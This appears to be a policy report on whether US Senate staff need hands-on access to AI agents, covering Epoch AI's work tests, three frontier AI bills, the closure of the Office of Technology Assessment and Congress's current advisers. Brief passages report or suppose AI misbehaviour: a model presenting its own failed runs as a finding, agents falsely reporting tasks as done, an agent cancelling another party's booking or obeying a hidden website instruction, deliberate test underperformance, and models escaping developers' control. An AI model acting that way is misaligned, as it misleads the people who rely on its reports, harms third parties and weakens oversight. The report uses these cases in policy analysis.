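The person giving a demonstration usually chooses the task, so the audience tends to see AI at its best. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he described asking it for "the most impressive thing" he could share with readers, and it produced a video on the first attempt. Someone who saw only the video would not learn how often the model fails. Mollick also warned that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He found these gaps harder to describe than before because they are no longer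 simple errors.

Lawmakers would learn more if they chose the task and watched the system attempt it several times. Staff could also prepare a task with a known answer, so the audience could see what the system missed. No published study seems to have measured whether a demonstration changed what a lawmaker knew.

### What did Epoch AI learn by testing models on its own work?

Some of the best evidence for hands-on testing comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Early in 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks from his own or his colleagues' jobs. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and the agents failed all three (*How close is AI to taking my job*).

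Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes. For each task, Epoch lists the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements it satisfies, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

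Epoch published another round in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A place at the top of the index therefore doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's work. The index was an imperfect guide in October too, when GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 but did no better on Epoch's tasks.

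Epoch's staff also found mistakes that a less expert reader could easily miss. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A Senate aide might well have believed that conclusion and put it in a memo. Epoch's researchers recognised the error because they run such experiments themselves.

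The test was useful because the testers had access to the models, knew what good work looked like, and compared the models' work with it point by point. Senate aides could make the same comparison on tasks they know well. An aide who has followed a tax bill for a year would probably notice if an agent's memo left out the reason a senator had opposed the previous version, while an AI researcher probably would not.

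This kind of testing takes time, which Senate staff have little of. Someone has to choose the tasks, write the requirements and grade the results, and Hong and colleagues say their test takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

Repeating a test also shows people how quickly AI is changing. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that task and has dropped it from the test. An aide who tried even an advanced agent only once would not see this change. METR's time horizons can show staff the general trend without hands-on use, but an aide who gave successive agents the same assignment would see what the trend means for their own job.

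Epoch's results are limited evidence about Congress. The tasks come from one research group, whose staff may prefer their own style of work. A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Epoch showed what careful testers can discover, but it didn't measure whether its staff's beliefs about AI became more accurate, so its results don't directly show that access improves understanding.

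### Can casual use make people's picture of AI worse?

Casual use can lead people to underestimate or overestimate AI, partly because better models' mistakes are harder to notice. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a 91-task test in which the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models often overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

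An aide who tries a weak model once and gets nonsense may decide that AI is overrated. Another aide may get a polished memo from a strong model and never notice that it omits an exception on page 212 of the source document. Giving both aides an advanced agent might show the first that AI is more capable than they thought, but lead the second to trust it even more.

Senators who use AI disagree about how reliable it is. Brian Schatz of Hawaii told NOTUS that it is wrong more often than people are. Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told the Washington Post that using ChatGPT is like being able to "sit there and talk to an expert", though it might not be completely correct, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Both could be right about the questions they ask, but neither judgement would show how AI performs on a long task without supervision.

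### Do legislators need to use what they regulate?

An aide who uses a chatbot every day may know little about the risks that an AI safety bill is meant to reduce. Similarly, most members of Congress fly as passengers, which teaches them little about metal fatigue. They still regulate aircraft they can't fly and medicines they have never taken.

Personal experience is a particularly poor way to learn about rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks, an aide who gives it 100 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^100). Staff can't safely test some other risks, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. For these risks, a senator needs results from specialists, and giving every aide an agent would make little difference.

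However, Congress can leave most of the technical work on aircraft and medicines to federal agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials before a company can sell a new drug. No federal agency has the same power over frontier AI. Congress may therefore have to settle more of the details itself, or at least understand the subject well enough to give an agency the right powers.

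A Supreme Court decision has also made it riskier for Congress to write vague laws. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court ruled that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still give an agency broad authority, but it has to do so clearly. Noveck (2025) told the Committee on House Administration that the ruling shifted responsibility for complex subjects from agency specialists to congressional offices that were "already stretched thin". Noveck also testified that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980.

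A basic understanding of agents could help aides check how a bill defines AI. If a bill defined AI as software that responds to a user's prompts, for example, a company might argue that the definition didn't cover an agent running on a schedule. An aide who had set up such an agent would probably notice the problem. An aide who had read a good explanation of how agents work, or asked an expert to check the definition, might notice it too.

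Some state legislators have regulated AI with experts' help. In 2022 Colorado limited the use of facial recognition by police and schools after six academics testified in favour of the bill. It won more Republican support than a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing, on which no academics testified and legislators voted along party lines. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped, but the comparison is only suggestive because the bills also differed in other ways, including how many industry groups opposed them.

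### Could enthusiasm for a product weaken oversight?

Staff who come to depend on a product may be reluctant to support rules that would restrict it or raise its price. The surveys that link greater use to more favourable opinions give some reason for concern. It is also a concern that a supplier could build its own policy preferences into a chatbot.

Some senators use AI and still want strict rules for it. Chris Murphy of Connecticut has called for strong regulation to protect children, and he uses Claude to help find the right phrase. "I see the benefit as much as I'm definitely afraid," he told NOTUS. Sanders remains one of the industry's loudest critics. Both men have strong public positions on AI, though, so their views are probably harder to change than those of an aide who is new to the subject.

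Experience with a product can also make staff harder to mislead. Transformer describes the aim of technical training for Congress as knowing which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. If a company's lobbyist says that its agent always asks permission before sending a message, an aide who has seen the agent send one without asking will know to challenge the claim. Comparing products might help further, because an aide who grades how three companies' agents handle the same bill has less reason to favour one company than an aide who relies on that company's agent every day.

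## Would better access improve the AI safety bills before Congress?

Better access would probably improve some clauses, especially those on what agents may do and who pays when they cause harm. It would help less with clauses on testing and the pace of development, and it would not settle the political disputes that have held up a Senate bill. Staff would still have no access to models that developers have not released, and those may be the models an AI safety law most needs to cover.

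### The three main bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress on 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsors the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

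All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and how much the regulator can demand.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
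| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model | An advanced model needs approval first | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | The regulator can require companies to set limits and keep to them |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government-set standards. It would also require companies to report incidents and would impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

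The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold before those measures began. Staff can see this problem without an agent, because METR publishes the trend.

### The stalled Senate talks

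Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. A day later, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

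Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care". The Commerce Secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that the federal courts would also have had a role. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

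The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any markup, the meeting where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Hashim and colleagues' list of serious bills in December includes nothing from these talks.

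More experience with agents would probably not have saved the bill. Whether federal law should override state law is a question about federalism. How strict the law should be depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and using an agent might make a senator either more or less worried about that. President Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, also has a lot of influence over whether any bill reaches the Senate floor.

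Access could still affect later versions of the bills. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Their sponsors will have to introduce them again, probably with changes, and staff who gained access to an agent this winter could use what they learned when drafting those changes.

### Which models should the law cover?

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, defined a frontier model by the computation used to train it. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later substantial modification of the model. Stricter tiers applied to developers that had spent more on AI over the previous 36 months.

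By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

An aide can't see any of these numbers by using an agent, but might notice that a model can do much more once it has a browser and can run code. That is a reason not to rely on training computation alone, because a model just below the threshold with good tools might be more dangerous than one just above it without them. To choose a sensible threshold, drafters would need developers' figures on computation and test results for models above and below it.

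### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law.

Experience with agents would help a drafter decide whether the regulator should approve only the model or the whole product. Someone who had used the same model as a chatbot and as an agent would know that it could do far more harm as an agent. If approval covered only the model, the developer could connect it to users' email a month later without seeking approval again. If approval covered the whole product, the regulator would have to review each new feature, and ChatGPT gained several this autumn.

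That experience would not show how much testing is enough. Suppose a standard required evidence that a model takes a certain dangerous action in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. To be 95% confident of this, testers would need to run about 3,000 tasks without seeing the action, because a model that took it in one in 1,000 tasks on average would still have a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without doing so (0.999^3,000). The result would apply only to similar tasks, and only if the model behaved the same way outside the test.

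Staffing also matters at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another proposed framework, warns that a requirement of this kind "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". In a hypothetical example, if five companies each released four models a year and each model took one team six weeks to test, the work would take 120 team-weeks a year. CAISI would need at least three teams, and more if several companies released models at once.

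### Evaluators inside companies

Schiff wrote in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give this job to government employees, who would test models before companies used them internally or released them.

The Institute for Security and Technology sees some advantages in government testing. Government testers might be faster and more independent, because a private industry of assessors would have to start from scratch and would have only about five frontier developers to assess. Private assessors may also hesitate to fail a model if they depend on its developer's fees, so drafters who prefer them need to consider who pays them.

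The law would also have to state what evaluators can see. Customers see the finished product with its safeguards switched on, but evaluators might need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, to find out what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. They might also need records of how the company's own staff use the model.

An aide who had compared an agent's final report with the log of its actions might think to ask for the logs, because the report can leave out a mistake. But the aide would be unlikely to discover the other requirements by using a product, and would do better to ask professional model evaluators. Congress may soon have more of them to ask, because a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Next year, staff could ask those auditors what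 the companies refused to show them.

### Liability for what an agent does

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

Hands-on experience would probably help most with this provision, because many of the hard cases could arise in an ordinary office. Suppose an aide asks an agent to find a room for a briefing. Every room is taken, so the agent cancels a charity's booking, and the charity loses its deposit. Neither the developer nor the aide intended this, but the aide's office had allowed the agent to cancel bookings. The drafter has to decide whether the office should share the cost.

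The answer might be different if the agent had followed an instruction hidden on the venue's website. Whoever hid it would have intended the cancellation, so the developer might argue that the action wasn't "unintended". If the agent had deleted the aide's own files instead, the victim would be the user, who might not count as a third party.

An aide who had watched agents make such mistakes would be more likely to write a clause that covered them. A lawyer with a good collection of incident reports could also write one, and would know more about how courts divide blame and what evidence a victim needs. For example, the charity could not prove much without the agent's log, so the law might have to require someone to keep it.

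The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a company's other duties. It opposes a blanket "safe harbour", a rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. But it notes that the framework it reviewed stated liability only as a principle, which someone still had to turn into a workable standard.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

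The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit what goes into developing a model, or require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development.

To write such a limit, the regulator has to measure growth. Suppose it barred companies from more than doubling the length of task their models can complete in six months. At METR's estimated rate, that length roughly triples in six months, so the leading companies would have to slow down. But the regulator would need to use the same tasks at the start and end of the period, and models soon solve most of the tasks in any fixed set. A company might also have reason to make its new model do badly on the test.

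Computation is easier to count, but better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same amount. A limit on computation could therefore slow progress much less than its drafters expected.

Trying each new agent would show an aide how fast public models were improving, but not how much of the work on a company's next model was being done by AI. Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track AI's share of that work, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

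Its sponsors were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Many people who build frontier models evidently think those tools aren't ready, which staff couldn't learn from using an AI product. Their view is a good reason to give the regulator flexible powers instead of writing a number into the law.

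### What has prompted stronger bills?

Lawmakers have proposed stronger bills this year, though the Senate's approved tools have not visibly changed. Incidents and expert warnings seem to explain the stronger bills better than experience with AI products does.

In July, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after what Baeza Garcia described as a hack by a rogue model (*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). When Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published the outline of their bill in November, Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings, and said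 they were still seeking advice on the text.

Schiff says he has spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in California. He doubts that everyone in Congress has done the same. He wrote the bill with the strictest approval requirement while serving in the Senate, which has approved fewer chatbots than the House. This is only one case, but it shows that talking with experts can be enough to produce an ambitious bill.

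An ambitious bill can still be badly drafted, and one written in response to an incident may focus on preventing a repeat. A drafter who had used agents might pay more attention to less dramatic failures, such as an agent that reports a task as finished when it isn't.

Staff also have to judge drafts that companies send them. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. An aide who is an expert user of Claude could still miss this problem, because it concerns how the draft would change the government's legal powers.

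### Models that companies hold back

Approving more AI products would not give Senate staff access to models that aren't on the market. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, for example, only selected organisations could use it, so staff could not have tried it even if the Sergeant at Arms had approved every AI product on sale.

The model influenced policy anyway. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after the announcement, most noticeably among senior Trump administration officials. Before then, the White House had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months and had mainly tried to override state AI safety laws. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the administration's approach as something close to approval before release.

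Lawmakers without access to such a model depend on briefings from the developer or the executive branch. A briefing can convey the main result, that the model can break into software, but the people giving it choose what to include. To judge how serious the risk is, staff would need to know how many attempts the model made, how often it succeeded, how much human help it had and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the tests.

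In a September letter to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what companies' unreleased models can do. They also accused companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of these models. The groups want mandatory independent audits, so they have a reason to stress the lack of information, but the restricted release of Mythos supports their basic point.

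If the most dangerous models never go on sale, a law that applies only when a company releases a model will miss them. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by also requiring tests before internal use. The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* aimed to oversee both the development and the deployment of frontier AI, and it defined a developer to include any organisation that had begun to train a frontier model. A drafter who thought of AI mainly as a product that people buy could easily overlook internal use, and access to a better product would not necessarily correct that.

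### What can a user find out?

A drafter who uses an agent can learn what it does with its permissions and how it fails. For example, the drafter can see whether it sends messages without approval and whether it reports the steps it skips. These observations are directly relevant to rules about permissions, records and liability.

A user learns much less about how developers use their own models. A company might let an unreleased model edit the company's software or run experiments on the next model, with permissions that customers' versions don't have. Training is also largely hidden, because a finished model doesn't come with a record of what the developer rewarded or which dangerous habits the developer tried to remove. Drafters who want to regulate either need companies' internal records, or reports from evaluators who have seen them.

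The security of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is even further from a user's experience. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A customer only sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers back, so an aide could use a model every day without learning how well the company protects the weights from theft. A drafter writing rules on that would need advice from security specialists who had inspected the company's systems.

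## Where does Congress get technical advice now?

Congress has its own researchers and auditors, who can explain AI, comment on a draft bill and sometimes answer a question within a day. None of them appears to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does, but it is part of the executive branch. Congress gets much of its other technical advice from the AI companies.

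### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress worried about depending on experts who had a stake in its decisions long before it had to regulate AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied on testimony from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early, independent advice on the likely benefits and harms of new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

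A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies. Its chair alternated between the two chambers, and OTA's director sat on it without a vote. The chair of any committee could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the ranking member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board.

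OTA's staff carried out each study with outside contractors and expert panels, and peer reviewers checked the result. The board then had to approve the report, according to Transformer. Reports compared Congress's options without recommending one. The law barred OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities.

OTA produced about 750 publications, from short background papers to full assessments. Starting in 1985, Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 employees, not counting contractors. OTA's budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, the agency's last full year.

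The Congressional Research Service credits OTA's assessments with helping to shape laws on national security, energy, the environment and health care. A probable example is a 1983 review in which OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. Congress barred most private employers from using them this way in 1988. Laws are usually hard to trace to one report, though, because OTA didn't tell Congress what to do.

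### Why did Congress close OTA?

Critics often complained that OTA was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA also gave faster help through briefings, testimony and short memos. Its supporters thought that thorough reports stayed useful longer, and Representative Rush Holt said in 2006 that many of them were still useful.

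Some Republicans thought OTA favoured Democrats, who had dominated Congress for most of OTA's existence. The best-known dispute was over President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Experts from the missile-defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the accuracy of OTA's study. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study. They advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Holt later said OTA could see that the technology wouldn't work as claimed and had reported this.

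A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. If Congress's advisers found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, supporters of strict rules would welcome the finding and opponents might call it biased. A board with equal numbers from each party would give both parties a say in which studies went ahead, though it couldn't prevent such disputes.

In 1995 a new Republican majority was trying to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, admitted that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) "has done a good job" but argued that other bodies, including the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye disagreed because GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and CRS was busy answering members' requests. Representative Henry Hyde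 supported a compromise that would have moved OTA's work into CRS with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money, but Congress closed OTA instead.

Later events mostly support Inouye. Congress closed OTA as a duplicate seven years before GAO did comparable work. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, after Congress had set aside up to $500,000 for a trial, and had produced only 16 by 2019.

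### Who advises Congress on AI today?

No single source of advice can use frontier systems, test them, answer quickly and work only for Congress.

| Source of advice | Can it use frontier systems? | Can it test them? | How fast can it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's technology team | Probably some, in a separate test environment | It has relevant skills but no known programme for frontier models | From a day for a quick question to many months for a full assessment |
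| CRS | It plans to try five commercial products | Only on its own office work, so far | By the office's deadline, though perhaps not in full |
| Senate committee staff | Only the approved chatbots, for official work | Not in any depth | At once, if they know the answer |
| Fellows in Senate offices | The same as other Senate staff, plus experience from earlier jobs | Not in any depth | At once, if they know the answer |
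| CAISI | Yes, including unreleased models | Yes | It has no known deadline for answering Congress |
| AI companies | Yes, including their own unreleased models | Yes | As fast as they choose |

### GAO's technology team

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. The team grew from 49 people that year to 166 by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

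The team answers some questions within 24 hours and typically takes three months to write a two-page summary of a technology. Full assessments take longer, partly because federal agencies and outside experts review each one. In 2023 and 2024, the team's staff and other GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and five individual members. They advised one committee's staff on several AI bills for six months before a markup.

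GAO's published work on AI seems to rely mainly on other people's findings. For a framework on national competitiveness in AI, GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed, surveyed and met with experts. In May 2026 it began to assess how AI has changed what cyberattackers can do, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in the project database of EPTA, a European network. That subject is close to the worries about Claude Mythos Preview, but none of the project's published questions requires GAO to test a model.

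GAO could probably do more testing itself. For a 2023 audit, it bought 12 prenatal supplements, had an accredited laboratory analyse them, and found that 11 did not fully match their labels. The audit took less than nine months. GAO could check commercial agents like this too, by giving several the same tasks and comparing the results with the companies' claims. Its Innovation Lab, which had eight data scientists in early 2025, might be able to run such a test, but only on models that developers sell.

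GAO's use of AI is at an early stage. In March 2026, GAO listed a generative AI tool for its staff as a "late-stage prototype". GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, places the agency at one of the lower two of three maturity levels in every area. GAO was also working on AI agents, so some of its staff may have more official experience with them than Senate aides do.

Budget pressure may slow this work. GAO avoided a proposed 40% cut, but more than 120 employees took early retirement or a buyout and about 45 more applied in a second round, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, told lawmakers GAO might take longer to start new work. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, asked for 5.9% more money, which would still leave GAO with about 10% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal year 2024.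 These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how the technology team has fared.

### The Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has about 400 policy analysts and attorneys, according to the website Legis1. They write reports and confidential memos, and brief members and staff. CRS director Karen Donfried said in June 2026 that when an office needs a fully cited memo sooner than CRS can write it, CRS asks what the member most urgently needs to know and sends that first (Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*). Full reports take longer. One about an AI executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June came out on 9 July, just over five weeks later.

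CRS has also tested six AI models for summarising bills. It tried them on about 1,000 bills over two years, and less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The figure "stunned" lawmakers at the hearing, and Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said it showed that policymakers can't have "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy.

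The test is weak evidence about current models. CRS had apparently finished it before drawing up a follow-up plan. Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, dates that plan to the first half of fiscal year 2026, so some of the models were probably at least two years old by the hearing. One model could also have done much better than the overall figure. The six models wrote 3,000 summaries, and fewer than 90 were acceptable. If each wrote 500 and one wrote nearly all of the acceptable ones, that model's success rate could have been almost 18%. Lawmakers who heard only the 3% figure may have underestimated what AI can do now.

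The Congressional Research Service (CRS) plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Copilot in fiscal year 2027. The Library of Congress, which includes CRS, has also asked for money to build its own AI platform. CRS could learn a lot from these projects about AI as an office tool, but much less about AI's dangers.

### Committee staff and fellows

Committee staff can use the same approved chatbots as other Senate staff, but they have too few technical specialists to advise them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in 2023 that Congress passed a law in 2009 to digitise medical records without addressing how hospitals would transfer them to each other. This omission slowed digitisation despite $30 billion of federal investment. Someone who had worked with hospital computers would probably have spotted the problem.

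Fellowships bring some of this experience into Congress. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career conservative staff. It also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

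Private funders, including technology companies, pay for some technology fellowships. Critics cited by Transformer object that the programmes too often have links to the industry. Even without instructions from a funder, a fellow who hopes to work for an AI company later might hesitate to propose a rule that the company dislikes. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do good on the whole, especially if fellows stay in government, but he asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

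A fellow can answer a question from the next desk, which is faster than waiting for GAO or CRS. But Senate fellows presumably have to follow the Senate's AI rules too, so their experience of frontier systems may come mostly from their previous jobs. At the current rate of progress, that experience could be out of date within a year.

### Closed forums and briefings

Senators can also question experts in private. In the summer of 2023 they attended closed briefings on AI. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. More than 150 people took part, including the heads of leading technology companies, academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and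 left most of the lawmaking to committees.

The forums exposed senators to many opinions in a few months, but they involved discussion rather than testing. Because the public and the press couldn't attend, outside experts also had less chance to challenge what company leaders said.

Some members of the House held a similar discussion in April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that their concerns ranged from federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots to AI systems refusing to let the military use lethal force. Such a meeting can help members decide what to ask, but they still need someone who can find the answers.

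### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI has access to unreleased AI models, which Congress's own advisers lack. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, and it had renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

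The companies took part voluntarily. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, the June executive order kept the testing voluntary and gave the government 30 days before a model's release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. CAISI may therefore have little time to investigate an unexpected result, even with full access. Representative Jay Obernolte has said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

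The administration decides what CAISI works on. Congress controls its funding and can call its officials to testify, but a Senate committee can't simply order it to test a particular model. In March 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed CAISI's focus areas, which included spreading AI through the economy, tracking competition with China and supporting secure deployment (NIST, 2026). The list has no separate entry for the risk that a developer might lose control of a model, although CAISI could study it as a security problem.

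GAO could give Congress an indirect check on CAISI. It has already reviewed research security at NIST, so it could also examine how CAISI chooses and carries out its tests. A review like that would help senators judge the quality of the testing, but they might still not see the results for an unreleased model, because the developer would probably consider those confidential.

### Lobbyists and company witnesses

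AI companies know their own systems best and spend heavily on lobbying. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million, according to Transformer. The total, $48.5 million, is slightly more than OTA's last budget, which was about $45 million in today's money. Google and Meta also lobby on many other subjects, so they spent less than these amounts on AI.

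Companies' advice can be accurate and still serve their interests. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but also makes money from chip sales that Congress may want to restrict. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) points out that junior aides are often no match for experienced lobbyists. Kosar thinks legislators need someone who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

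Suppose a company witness tells a Senate committee that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests in the company's tests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.99^100). GAO or CRS could help an aide prepare a question about repeated attempts, perhaps within a day. To check the 99% figure, the committee would need the company's records or an independent tester with access to the model.

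## What would give legislatures the means to evaluate AI?

Congress could give itself better AI tools, staff who know how to use them, independent tests, or a legal right to see what AI companies know about their own systems. A right of access would do the most to help Congress evaluate unreleased models and would cost little, but it probably needs a new law. The AI requests that reached appropriators for fiscal year 2027 mostly concern tools and training.

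| Proposal | What it requires | What it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approval of AI tools | More reviewers and new internal rules | Staff's access to products on sale |
| An AI platform at the Library of Congress | An appropriation | Analysis of confidential congressional data |
| C-TECH, a House office for AI training | An appropriation and a new office | Staff's use of the tools they already have |
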